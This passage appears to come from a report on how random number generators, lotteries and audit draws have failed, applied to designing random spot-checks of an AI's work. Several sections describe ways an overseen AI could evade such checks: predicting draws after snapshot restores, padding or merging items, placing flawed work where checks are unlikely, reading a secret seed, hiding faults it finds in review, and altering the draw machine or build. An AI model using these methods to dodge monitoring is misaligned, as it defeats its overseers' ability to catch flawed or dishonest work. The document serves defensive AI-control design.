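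The checks that ran on the device were no better. One rejected a random number if it matched the previous one, but a deterministic generator rarely produces the same number twice in a row. Another required the 32 random bytes behind a wallet seed to contain at least five different values, which is true of almost any generator's output. The newer firmware then hashed the bytes, which made the result look uniform but did not increase the number of possible results.

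Coinkite has since removed the software generator from the build and added an automatic check that fails the build unless `rng_get` comes from the hardware generator's code and the old software file supplies no functions. An outside reviewer tested a real device and saw it read the hardware generator eight times while producing 32 bytes, as expected when each read supplies four bytes. Another reviewer rebuilt one release and matched every byte of code and data. According to Coldcard's security page, these checks cover specific parts of the repair and are not a complete audit.

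The current firmware for the newer models also requires the owner to contribute 50 dice rolls, 128 coin flips, or 65 key presses with unpredictable timing. Owners who use dice or coins can repeat the mixing on an offline computer and compare the results. Requiring this contribution is the most useful change for a draw, because it would still protect the result if the build check missed another fault.

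### Failure reported as success

In other cases, a program called the right function but received bad values from it. Many processors have an instruction named RDSEED that returns bits from a built-in entropy source. The source can't always keep up with demand, so the instruction sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. If it failed, programs are supposed to discard the value and try again.

AMD (2025) confirmed that on its Zen 5 processors, RDSEED could return zero too often while the flag showed success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit form. AMD says an attacker running software on the same machine might be able to influence the values. It began releasing fixes in October 2025 and advised users in the meantime to switch to the 64-bit form, turn the instruction off, or treat every zero as a failure. With the 32-bit form, treating zeros as failures rarely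 discards a valid value, since a working source returns zero only once in about 4.3 billion values.

The effect on a draw would depend on how the operator used the numbers. Suppose a program checks an item when the random number falls in the highest 6% of its range, and one value in five is a false zero. The check rate then falls to 4.8%, below the 5% threshold in the earlier example. If the program checked items in the lowest 6% instead, every false zero would cause a check, and the rate would rise to 24.8%. AMD did not say how often false zeros occurred, so one in five is only an illustration.

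### A weak generator behind a trusted name

A programmer who needs random numbers usually calls a function from a well-known library without reading its code. CryptoJS is a library of standard cryptographic methods for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-71851 Detail*, an August 2026 entry in the US government's list of software flaws, the random number function in nearly every 3.x version of the library relied on a weak generator. That generator took its seed from JavaScript's ordinary random numbers, which aren't meant for security.

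A program that asked this function for 128 bits got one of only about 2^39 (550 billion) possible results. Asking for 256 bits raised the number to about 2^47, which made the result only 256 times as hard to guess, instead of 2^128 times. Version 4.0.0 corrected the fault. Somebody reviewing a program that used an older version would have seen it request 128 random bits from a cryptography library, which looks correct.

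Weak random number generators have caused repeated thefts from software wallets. The Hacker News reports that the security company Coinspect disclosed one such flaw, which it named Ill Bloom, in July 2026. In one sweep on 27 May, thieves took about $3.1 million from 431 wallets whose software had used a weak generator. Some of the wallets dated back to 2018. Coinspect had identified five faulty wallet programs by searching public code and taking apart apps whose code was not public.

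### Lost seeding

In 2006, a developer working on Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from the OpenSSL cryptography library because a debugging tool had produced warnings about it. That code mixed almost all the randomness into the library's random number generator. The only varying input left was the process number, which the operating system gives each running program and which had at most 32,768 values. For nearly two years, the affected machines therefore generated keys of each type and length from a short list that anyone could compute. Debian disclosed the fault in May 2008.

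Testing any single key would have revealed nothing wrong, because the rest of the generator still worked. Comparing enough keys from different machines would have made the fault obvious. With 32,768 equally likely values, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 214 keys.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-13199* (2026), an entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports a milder fault in the Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The computer's start-up firmware passed non-random seed values to the operating system. The system also collects randomness from other sources, so the entry reports only that the fault may lower the quality of random numbers or delay start-up until the system has collected enough randomness. For a draw, a delay is much better than lower-quality randomness, because the system produces no predictable number that someone could use.

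### Repeated state

A virtual machine's owner can save a *snapshot* of its entire memory, including the state of any running random number generator, and restore it later. If the owner restores it twice, the generator can produce the same numbers both times. In 2010, Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed that widely used web software repeated supposedly random values after a restore, which could expose encrypted connections and a server's signing key.

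Suppose that on Monday a program picks items 14, 52 and 80 from a list of 100 for people to check. The machine then crashes, and the operator restores it from a snapshot saved before that draw. If Tuesday's list also has 100 items, the program may pick 14, 52 and 80 again. An AI that found out which items people checked on Monday could then predict Tuesday's draw. If it could also cause the crash, it could create this situation on purpose.

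Since 2022, Linux has been able to detect that a virtual machine was restored from a snapshot and reseed its random number generator, provided the software running the virtual machine supplies a new identification number at each restore. A program that keeps a separate generator in its own memory may not detect the restore. Reading fresh bits from the operating system for every draw avoids that problem, as does running the draw on a physical machine.

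### Bits that a neighbour can read

A random number generator can work correctly and still leak its output. Modern processors have several *cores*, each of which can run a different program. In June 2020, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and their colleagues disclosed a flaw in many Intel processors, which they called CrossTalk. Values from the processor's random number instructions passed through a small area of temporary storage shared by all the cores, and a program on one core could read values left there by a program on another. The researchers used this flaw to recover a secret key from a protected area of the processor after that area had made a single digital signature.

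Intel released a correction that clears the shared storage but makes the instructions much slower. The flaw let an attacker read the bits but not influence them, so no test of the bits could have revealed it. An operator would have been wrong to assume that running an AI's programs and the draw on different cores of one processor kept them separate.

### What surveys of real devices find

Most of these cases came to light through a theft or a chance discovery, so large surveys give a better idea of how common bad randomness is. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected millions of public keys from machines on the internet. An RSA public key is the product of two secret primes, and if two keys share a prime, anyone can find it quickly by calculating their largest common factor. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, which reveals that they are 7 × 11 and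 7 × 13.

Properly random keys would practically never share a prime. The survey found enough shared primes to work out the private keys of about 0.5% of the machines that offered encrypted web connections. Most of the vulnerable machines were devices such as routers and firewalls. Many had generated their keys when first switched on, before the operating system had gathered much randomness. A program that makes its first draw just after a restart could have the same problem.

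*DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) measured cryptography on about 600 million phones and other Android devices, collecting 1.5 trillion samples over two months in 2024. Random numbers usually stay hidden inside the signatures and encrypted messages that use them, so the researchers gave the devices known keys, which let them recover many of the numbers afterwards.

They sorted these numbers into about 113,000 groups, mostly by device model and type of number, and ran statistical tests on each. Only 42 groups failed, but the failures involved chips from several manufacturers. One device with a MediaTek chip produced some byte values much more often than others, and about 12 kilobytes of its output were enough to reveal the fault. They also tested 505 million RSA keys and found 94 weak ones. Google traced the weak keys to a flaw it had already fixed.

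These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary devices, but statistical tests detect only uneven output, so a phone with COLDCARD's fault would probably have passed. Moghimi and colleagues warn that software errors can produce weak values even on a device with a certified generator. For example, even if COLDCARD's hardware generator had been certified, the firmware would still have taken its wallet seeds from the software generator.

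### How well AI finds these faults

Shortly after the thefts, Coinkite said it had to assume that somebody had found the flaw by using AI to review its public code. CoinLab reports that the November postmortem offers no evidence for this assumption and says that nobody knows who carried out the thefts or how they found the flaw.

The company's own review is more direct evidence. A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite used what it called one of the best available AI models to look for security problems in its code. The model didn't find this fault or any other serious one. Coinkite hasn't published enough about the review to show whether the model saw all of the relevant code, which was spread across several projects.

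AI did much better once people knew there was something to find. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that several developers immediately reproduced the attack with help from leading models. *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, by wublock, reports users' claims that two AI tools found the faulty path, one in about eight minutes and the other in about 20. Nobody has independently reproduced those two tests, and the users didn't fully disclose which models and code versions they used.

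The later users may have done better because they had better tools, or because a fault in a random number generator is much easier to find when a reviewer is told to look for one. The second explanation probably matters more, since the Coinkite review took place only weeks earlier. If so, an operator should ask an AI reviewer for a general security review and also ask it to trace every step that produces the bits for a draw, starting from their exact source.

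Broader tests suggest that AI is good at finding software flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. Together, the entrants found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. AI models have become much more capable since then. But the flaws in that competition could make a program crash or misbehave in a way that a tool could detect, so the systems could confirm what they had found. A program that calls the wrong generator keeps working normally, so to spot the error, a reviewer has to know which generator the developers intended to use.

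Attackers and defenders can use the same models, but a defender has to find and repair every serious fault, while an attacker needs only one. Publishing a fault also helps attackers immediately, but a repair takes time to install. An operator who learns of a fault in the generator used for a draw should therefore assume that a capable AI can already exploit it, and should check everything rather than rely on the draw until the repair is in place.

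If the AI reviewing the code is the one that the draw is used to oversee, it might find a fault and not report it. Another copy of the same model is no better, because copies count as one party. The AI's review can still be useful if it reports a fault that people can confirm, but a review that reports no faults is not evidence that the code is sound.

### Which checks the cases support

Each of these faults got past at least one reasonable check, and most would have been visible to a different one.

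| Fault | A check that misses it | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| COLDCARD used a software generator | Confirming that the hardware code is present | Tracing which function supplies the bits |
| RDSEED returned false zeros | Reading the success flag | Counting zeros in the values received |
| CryptoJS used a weak generator | Reading the program that calls it | Reading the library's own code |
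| Debian lost its seeding | Testing one machine's keys | Comparing keys from many machines |
| A restored snapshot repeated numbers | Testing either run separately | Comparing the two runs |
| Intel cores shared random values | Any test of the bits | Examining the processor's design |

The COLDCARD case shows the value of tracing the path in the finished program. A reviewer can start from the instruction that decides whether to check an item and follow each call to the entropy source. The reviewer has to do this on the version that will run, because no single source file shows which function the linker chose. An automatic build check like Coinkite's can then make sure later changes don't break the connection.

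To support this review, an operator can switch off the source on a test machine, restart the machine and ask for a draw. If the program still produces one, some of its randomness comes from elsewhere. Das used the same reasoning when replacing the diode in a noise circuit with a steady voltage. An older COLDCARD would have failed this test because it would have kept producing wallet seeds with its hardware generator switched off.

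The test also shows whether the program *fails closed*, meaning that it stops when it can't get good randomness. Block found start-up code in the newer COLDCARD models that could have ignored certain errors and continued without fresh random bits, although ordinary failures of the security chips seemed to halt the device. The safest rule is to treat any failed draw as one that requires a check, as when a contributor refuses to reveal.

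Failing closed helps only if the program recognises the failure, and in AMD's case the flag showed success, so operators also need to monitor the values themselves. Health tests on the raw bits can detect a source that has stopped working or become badly uneven. They would not have helped COLDCARD's owners, because the hardware generator was working and the wallet seeds came from somewhere else.

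Monitoring can cover that case too if the operator records the raw bits and later uses them to recalculate the draw on another machine. A different result means that the program used some other input. The record has to stay as secret as the draw until the AI finishes the work the draw covers. Generators that mix in system timings are harder to check this way, because the operator would have to record every timing. This is another advantage of a design that takes fresh bits from a physical source for each draw, as NIST's RBG3 construction does.

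None of these checks is reliable if the AI can change the machine that makes the draw. An AI with that access could deliberately introduce an error like COLDCARD's, which came from one misunderstood option and went unnoticed for five years. It could also restore an old snapshot or replace a library. Even without permission to change anything, an AI that shares the machine may be able to read the clock values used to generate a weak seed or, on a flawed processor, the random bits themselves.

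The draw should therefore run on a separate physical machine that the AI can't write to or run programs on. The computers that compile the machine's software and the libraries that software includes need the same protection. Coinkite's new check runs while the firmware is being built, so an AI that controlled the build computer could remove the check and put the old generator back.

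## Holding the draw: the list, the timing and later checks

The COLDCARD fault was accidental, but Eddie Tipton deliberately created a similar one in machines that picked the winning numbers for several American state lotteries. He was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied equipment to dozens of lotteries, and he wrote the software for its random number generators.

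### The insider

Tipton's machines worked properly on all but three dates of the year. On those dates, an altered file made them use a formula whose inputs Tipton knew, if the draw took place in the evening on one of two days of the week. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), four draws of the state's Megabucks game met these conditions between December 2007 and December 2010. The game had about 314 draws in that time, so a test on a randomly chosen day would almost certainly have found the generator working properly. The numbers from the four rigged draws looked as random as any others.

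Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had given him index cards with several sets of numbers, including the set that won a $2 million jackpot on 29 December 2007. Megabucks players pick six numbers out of 49, so a fair draw has about 14 million possible results, or 23.7 bits of min-entropy. If the cards held 100 sets, the draw had at most 6.6 bits for anyone who had seen them. Foreknowledge can therefore be valuable even if it only narrows the result to a short list.

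An outside firm had checked and certified the association's code, but Wisconsin's machines picked the winning numbers with an altered file that the association had not submitted. Accounts differ on how it got there. According to court documents quoted in Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot-rigging scandal*, someone installed the extra code after the review. Rhodes said Tipton had boasted of swapping in his own file while an outside auditor watched online, and of giving it the same size and checksum as the approved one. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and simple kinds guard only against accidental damage. An inspector could have found the difference by comparing a cryptographic hash of the file in the machine with a hash of the certified file, using equipment that Tipton didn't control.

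Physical security didn't stop Tipton either. The computer for one of the rigged games had no network connection and stood in a locked, glass-walled room, but he was one of the people with a legitimate reason to go in. An AI that maintains the machine used for a draw would have the same kind of access.

The fraud came to light because Tipton bought a winning ticket for the $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot at a shop in Iowa in December 2010, although the association's employees were not allowed to play. Rob Sand, who prosecuted the case, describes what followed in A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022). Nobody made a credible claim for 11 months. Then a Canadian lawyer claimed the prize but couldn't describe the clothes the buyer wore in the shop's video. On the last possible day, another lawyer claimed it for a trust in Belize and refused to name the buyer. The lottery asked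 for an investigation, and after prosecutors released the video in 2014, two or three people recognised Tipton's voice.

Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) recounts that a jury convicted Tipton in 2015 without seeing any altered code. Someone had wiped every machine that investigators had found by then. But Wisconsin had put its three old machines in locked storage, and examiners found the altered file there. When they recreated the conditions of the four rigged draws, the machines produced the same winning numbers. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* reports that the Iowa Supreme Court later overturned the first conviction because the investigation had taken too long. Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge.

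An audit after Tipton's arrest found that the association lacked security protocols and oversight. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that the Iowa Lottery's security chief then recommended suspending four games. The lottery refused, partly because the auditor had seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the weaknesses. That was a poor reason, since Tipton had exploited them for years and left almost no evidence.

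### Who gets how many entries

A draw can also be unfair because some participants have more entries than others. The United States limits the number of new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, and holds a lottery when demand exceeds the limit. Until 2024, the lottery selected registrations, so someone with registrations from four employers had four entries. In the lottery for fiscal year 2024, the government selected 188,400 of 758,994 eligible registrations. A person with one registration therefore had about a 25% chance of being selected, while a person with four had about a 68% chance of being selected at least once.

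A 2024 Department of Homeland Security rule, *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity*, made the lottery select people rather than registrations. The lottery identified people by their passports or travel documents, so extra registrations no longer improved anyone's chances. EIG Law's *FY26 H-1B Cap Selection Numbers Released by USCIS* gives the official selection figures.

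| Fiscal year | Lottery selects | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people who had more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Registrations | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | Registrations | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | People | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | People | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

The numbers of people and employers hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year*, so the fall in registrations came almost entirely from a drop in extra entries. The immigration agency credits both the new rule and its fraud investigations. The further fall in 2026 is weaker evidence that the rule worked, because the registration fee had risen from $10 to $215. A different selection process has applied since March 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Annual H-1B Registration Window Opens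 in March 2026 With New Selection Process* (2026).

If reviewers check a fixed number of items, an AI that wants to avoid checks may pad the list to lower each item's chance of being picked. If they check each item with a fixed probability, it may merge items instead. At a 6% check rate, ten flawed reports have a 46% chance of at least one check if the AI submits them separately, but only a 6% chance if it submits them as a single item. Operators should therefore define an entry by something the AI can't multiply or merge, such as a task that a person assigned.

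### Capsules that needed more mixing

On 1 December 1969, the US government held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put all 366 possible birthdays into plastic capsules, and people drew them by hand from a large glass jar. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, got number 1. The government eventually called up men with numbers up to 195.

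In a fair draw, each month's numbers should average about 183.5. The average was 206 for January to June and 161 for July to December. December averaged 121.5, and 26 of its 31 dates got numbers low enough for men to be called up, compared with an average of 16 or 17 in a fair draw. The statistician Stephen Fienberg analysed the results in *Science* in 1971. The correlation between a date's place in the year and its draft number was about −0.23. Fewer than one in 10,000 fair draws would produce a correlation that strong.

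The likely cause was how officials filled the box. They added the capsules a month at a time, starting with January, and mixed each new month with the earlier ones. The December capsules went in last and were mixed the least, so many probably ended up near the top of the jar. For the next lottery, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for numbers, and loaded the capsules in random orders that statisticians had prepared.

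It took no tampering to make the 1969 draw unfair, and the millions of people who watched it on television couldn't see the problem. The problem was detectable statistically only because there were so many capsules. With 20 capsules, about one fair draw in three would show a correlation at least as strong as the one in 1969. An AI that knew how reviewers filled such a jar could put its worst work where they were least likely to draw it.

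### What observers need to see

Election officials have developed the best public procedures for random checks. In many American states, scanners count paper ballots, and auditors then examine a random sample by hand. Anyone who knew the sample in advance could alter the count for the other ballots, just as an AI that can foresee checks can cheat on the work that won't be checked.

In *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006), Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed selecting the sample with ten-sided dice, one for each digit. If the dice show 7, 3, 2 and 3, auditors examine precinct 7,323. Cordero acknowledged that every method they considered had pitfalls, and that some election officials were wary of dice because of their association with gambling. Joseph Hall, a researcher on election audits, warned against using software to select the sample, because someone could modify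 the software and it is very hard to verify. He recommended counting the selected ballots soon after the draw, so that the same observers could watch officials unseal them.

Cordero, Wagner and Dill wanted the procedure to be simple, efficient, robust and verifiable, and most citizens to understand why it works. They also distinguished between observing a procedure and verifying it. The audience at a card trick can observe it, for example, but can't verify that the magician did only what they saw.

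Two years later, *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, argued that dice failed this test. A dishonest official could swap in a loaded die or put a little glue on one side, and nobody could prove afterwards that the dice on the table were the ones observers had examined. Dice were also slow. Selecting 400 items would take more than half an hour of continuous rolling, and audit methods that need a separate random number for each ballot could take months.

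In one proposal, each interested party rolls dice at home, records 50 digits and brings them to the draw in a sealed envelope. Officials open the envelopes in public, combine the digits into a seed, and use a published deterministic generator to select the ballots. One honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable, and anyone can rerun the calculation. In commit-and-reveal, a participant can refuse to reveal their contribution, but here officials have every envelope before they open the first. The envelopes must be guarded until then, because anyone who secretly read them all would know the result.

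### Colorado's procedure

Colorado uses public dice rolls only to set the seed. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) requires each county, by the tenth day after the election, to finish its count and upload a *ballot manifest*, a list of where it has stored every batch of ballots. Counties also upload records of how the scanner read each ballot, if their equipment keeps them. They also send a hash of each file, which would expose any later change.

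The county has to keep the manifest independently of the voting system, so the equipment under audit doesn't write the list from which auditors choose. The number of ballot records must also match the number of ballot cards in the manifest. An operator could similarly keep an AI from writing the list of its own work by taking that list from the system that assigns its tasks, on a machine the AI can't change.

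On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting announced at least a week earlier. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have at least 20 digits. Staff roll it if nobody comes. The state publishes the digits immediately, feeds them into a generator based on the SHA-256 hash function, and publishes the list of selected ballots by the end of the day. People from different parties then compare the seals on the containers with the official log and retrieve the ballots.

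If the sample doesn't give strong enough evidence that the result is right, officials select more ballots, continuing to a full hand count if necessary. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a recent draw that used 20 dice.

### An example with 20 digits

Suppose an AI has written 500 reports and reviewers want to check 30 of them. They number the reports, store copies where the AI can't change them, and publish a hash of the numbered list. Then they roll a ten-sided die 20 times and get the seed 73908 14625 50371 98264. There are 10^20 equally likely seeds, so a seed drawn this way has about 66 bits of min-entropy.

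A program attaches the number 1 to the seed, calculates the SHA-256 hash of the result and reads it as a whole number. It divides that number by 500 and adds 1 to the remainder. If the hash were 7,312, the remainder would be 312 and reviewers would check report 313. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, but the calculation is the same. The program then repeats this with 2, 3 and so on, skipping any report it has already selected, until it has 30. Anyone with the seed, the list and the rule can get the same 30 reports.

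Rescorla (2009) warned in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* that small seeds give an attacker an advantage. A three-digit seed allows only 1,000 possible samples, and an AI that knew how reviewers would number its reports could calculate all of them before the roll. The average report would be in 60 samples, but the least-sampled of the 500 would be in only about 40. Its chance of being checked would be 4%, below the 5% threshold in the earlier example. With a 20-digit seed, every report has a 6% chance to within a few parts in a billion, so even an AI that could list every sample would gain nothing.

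In *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, Rivest (2008) proposed a formula that observers could check with a pocket calculator. This would make verification easier for the public, but SHA-256 is safer against a capable AI because cryptographers have studied it much more closely.

### The order of the steps

A draw over finished work has five steps, and changing their order can defeat even perfect dice.

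1. Operators fix the list, its numbering and the rule for using the random value. If anyone can renumber the reports after the roll, they can swap report 313 for a harmless one. If the rule is still open, they can choose the interpretation that suits them.
2. The AI's work becomes final. If the AI can still edit report 313 after the draw, it can repair that report and leave the other flawed ones alone. Colorado's sealed containers prevent the same thing.
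3. Operators make the draw at a time they announced earlier. A single scheduled draw in front of witnesses prevents anyone from making several in private and publishing the one they like.
4. Reviewers check whatever the draw selected. One optional redraw can cut a 6% chance of a check to 0.36%. A reroll is harmless only if the rule required it in advance, as when four dice show 6,449 and the list has 5,000 items. Adding a second sample is also safe, provided reviewers still check the first.
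5. Operators record the list, the seed, the selected items and the exact version of the program, and keep the machine. Wisconsin's stored machines show why this matters.

### When the result has to stay secret

Colorado can publish its seed immediately because the ballots are already in sealed containers. Public dice work just as well for choosing which of an AI's finished reports to check. Like a public beacon, they don't work for choosing in advance which tasks to watch live or when to hold an unannounced inspection. But if the operators make the draw in private, outsiders can't tell whether they drew the result or chose it.

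Operators can reduce this conflict by committing to a secret seed before the work starts and revealing it once the AI has finished. They draw the seed at random and publish its hash, together with the rule that uses the seed to choose which tasks to watch. After the reveal, anyone can confirm that the seed matches the hash and that the operators watched the tasks the rule selected.

A secret seed has to be much longer than Colorado's 20 digits. An AI that sees the hash of a 20-digit seed can try every possible seed until one matches, and the world's bitcoin miners together calculate that many hashes in a fraction of a second. A seed made from 78 rolls of a ten-sided die has about 259 bits, which gives far too many possibilities to search.

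The published hash proves that the operators didn't change the seed afterwards, but not that they chose it at random. They might have tried a thousand seeds and kept one that spared a favourite project. To rule this out, they can commit to a secret seed first and then combine it with a later value from a public beacon. The operators can't choose the beacon's value, and the AI can't calculate the result without the secret seed.

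Operators also have to wait until every task governed by the seed is over before revealing it. If one seed covers a month, revealing it after the first week lets the AI predict the draws for the rest of the month. Using a separate seed for each day lets outsiders verify the draws sooner. The AI can still learn from published results which kinds of work people check. If that would help it too much, operators can show the results to an independent auditor instead of publishing them.

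### What a later audit can find

An auditor with good records can detect many failures. A changed list no longer matches its hash, and rerunning the program reveals a wrong selection. Counting entries by person or task exposes duplicates, and comparing many results with the order of the list can show poor mixing. If the operators kept the machine, the auditor can also look for altered software, as examiners did in Wisconsin.

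Copying a seed changes none of these records. If the AI reads the seed before it starts work, the seed still matches its published hash, the program still selects the right items, and reviewers find no problems with those items. Tipton had to alter software to control the numbers, but an AI trying only to avoid checks may need only to read a file. Asked whether other lottery frauds go undetected, Sand questioned in an A&E Crime + Investigation interview how anyone would know.

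Even if the records don't show that the AI foresaw the secret draw, its work may. After the work is finished, reviewers can roll dice in public to select a second sample from the items the secret draw didn't select. If the AI foresaw the draw and cheated on 10% of these items, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one bad item. If it cheated on only 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, assuming they recognise every bad item they see. Much worse work in the second sample than in the first would be strong evidence of foreknowledge. An AI that had learned the outcomes but was waiting for a more valuable opportunity to use them would pass both checks.
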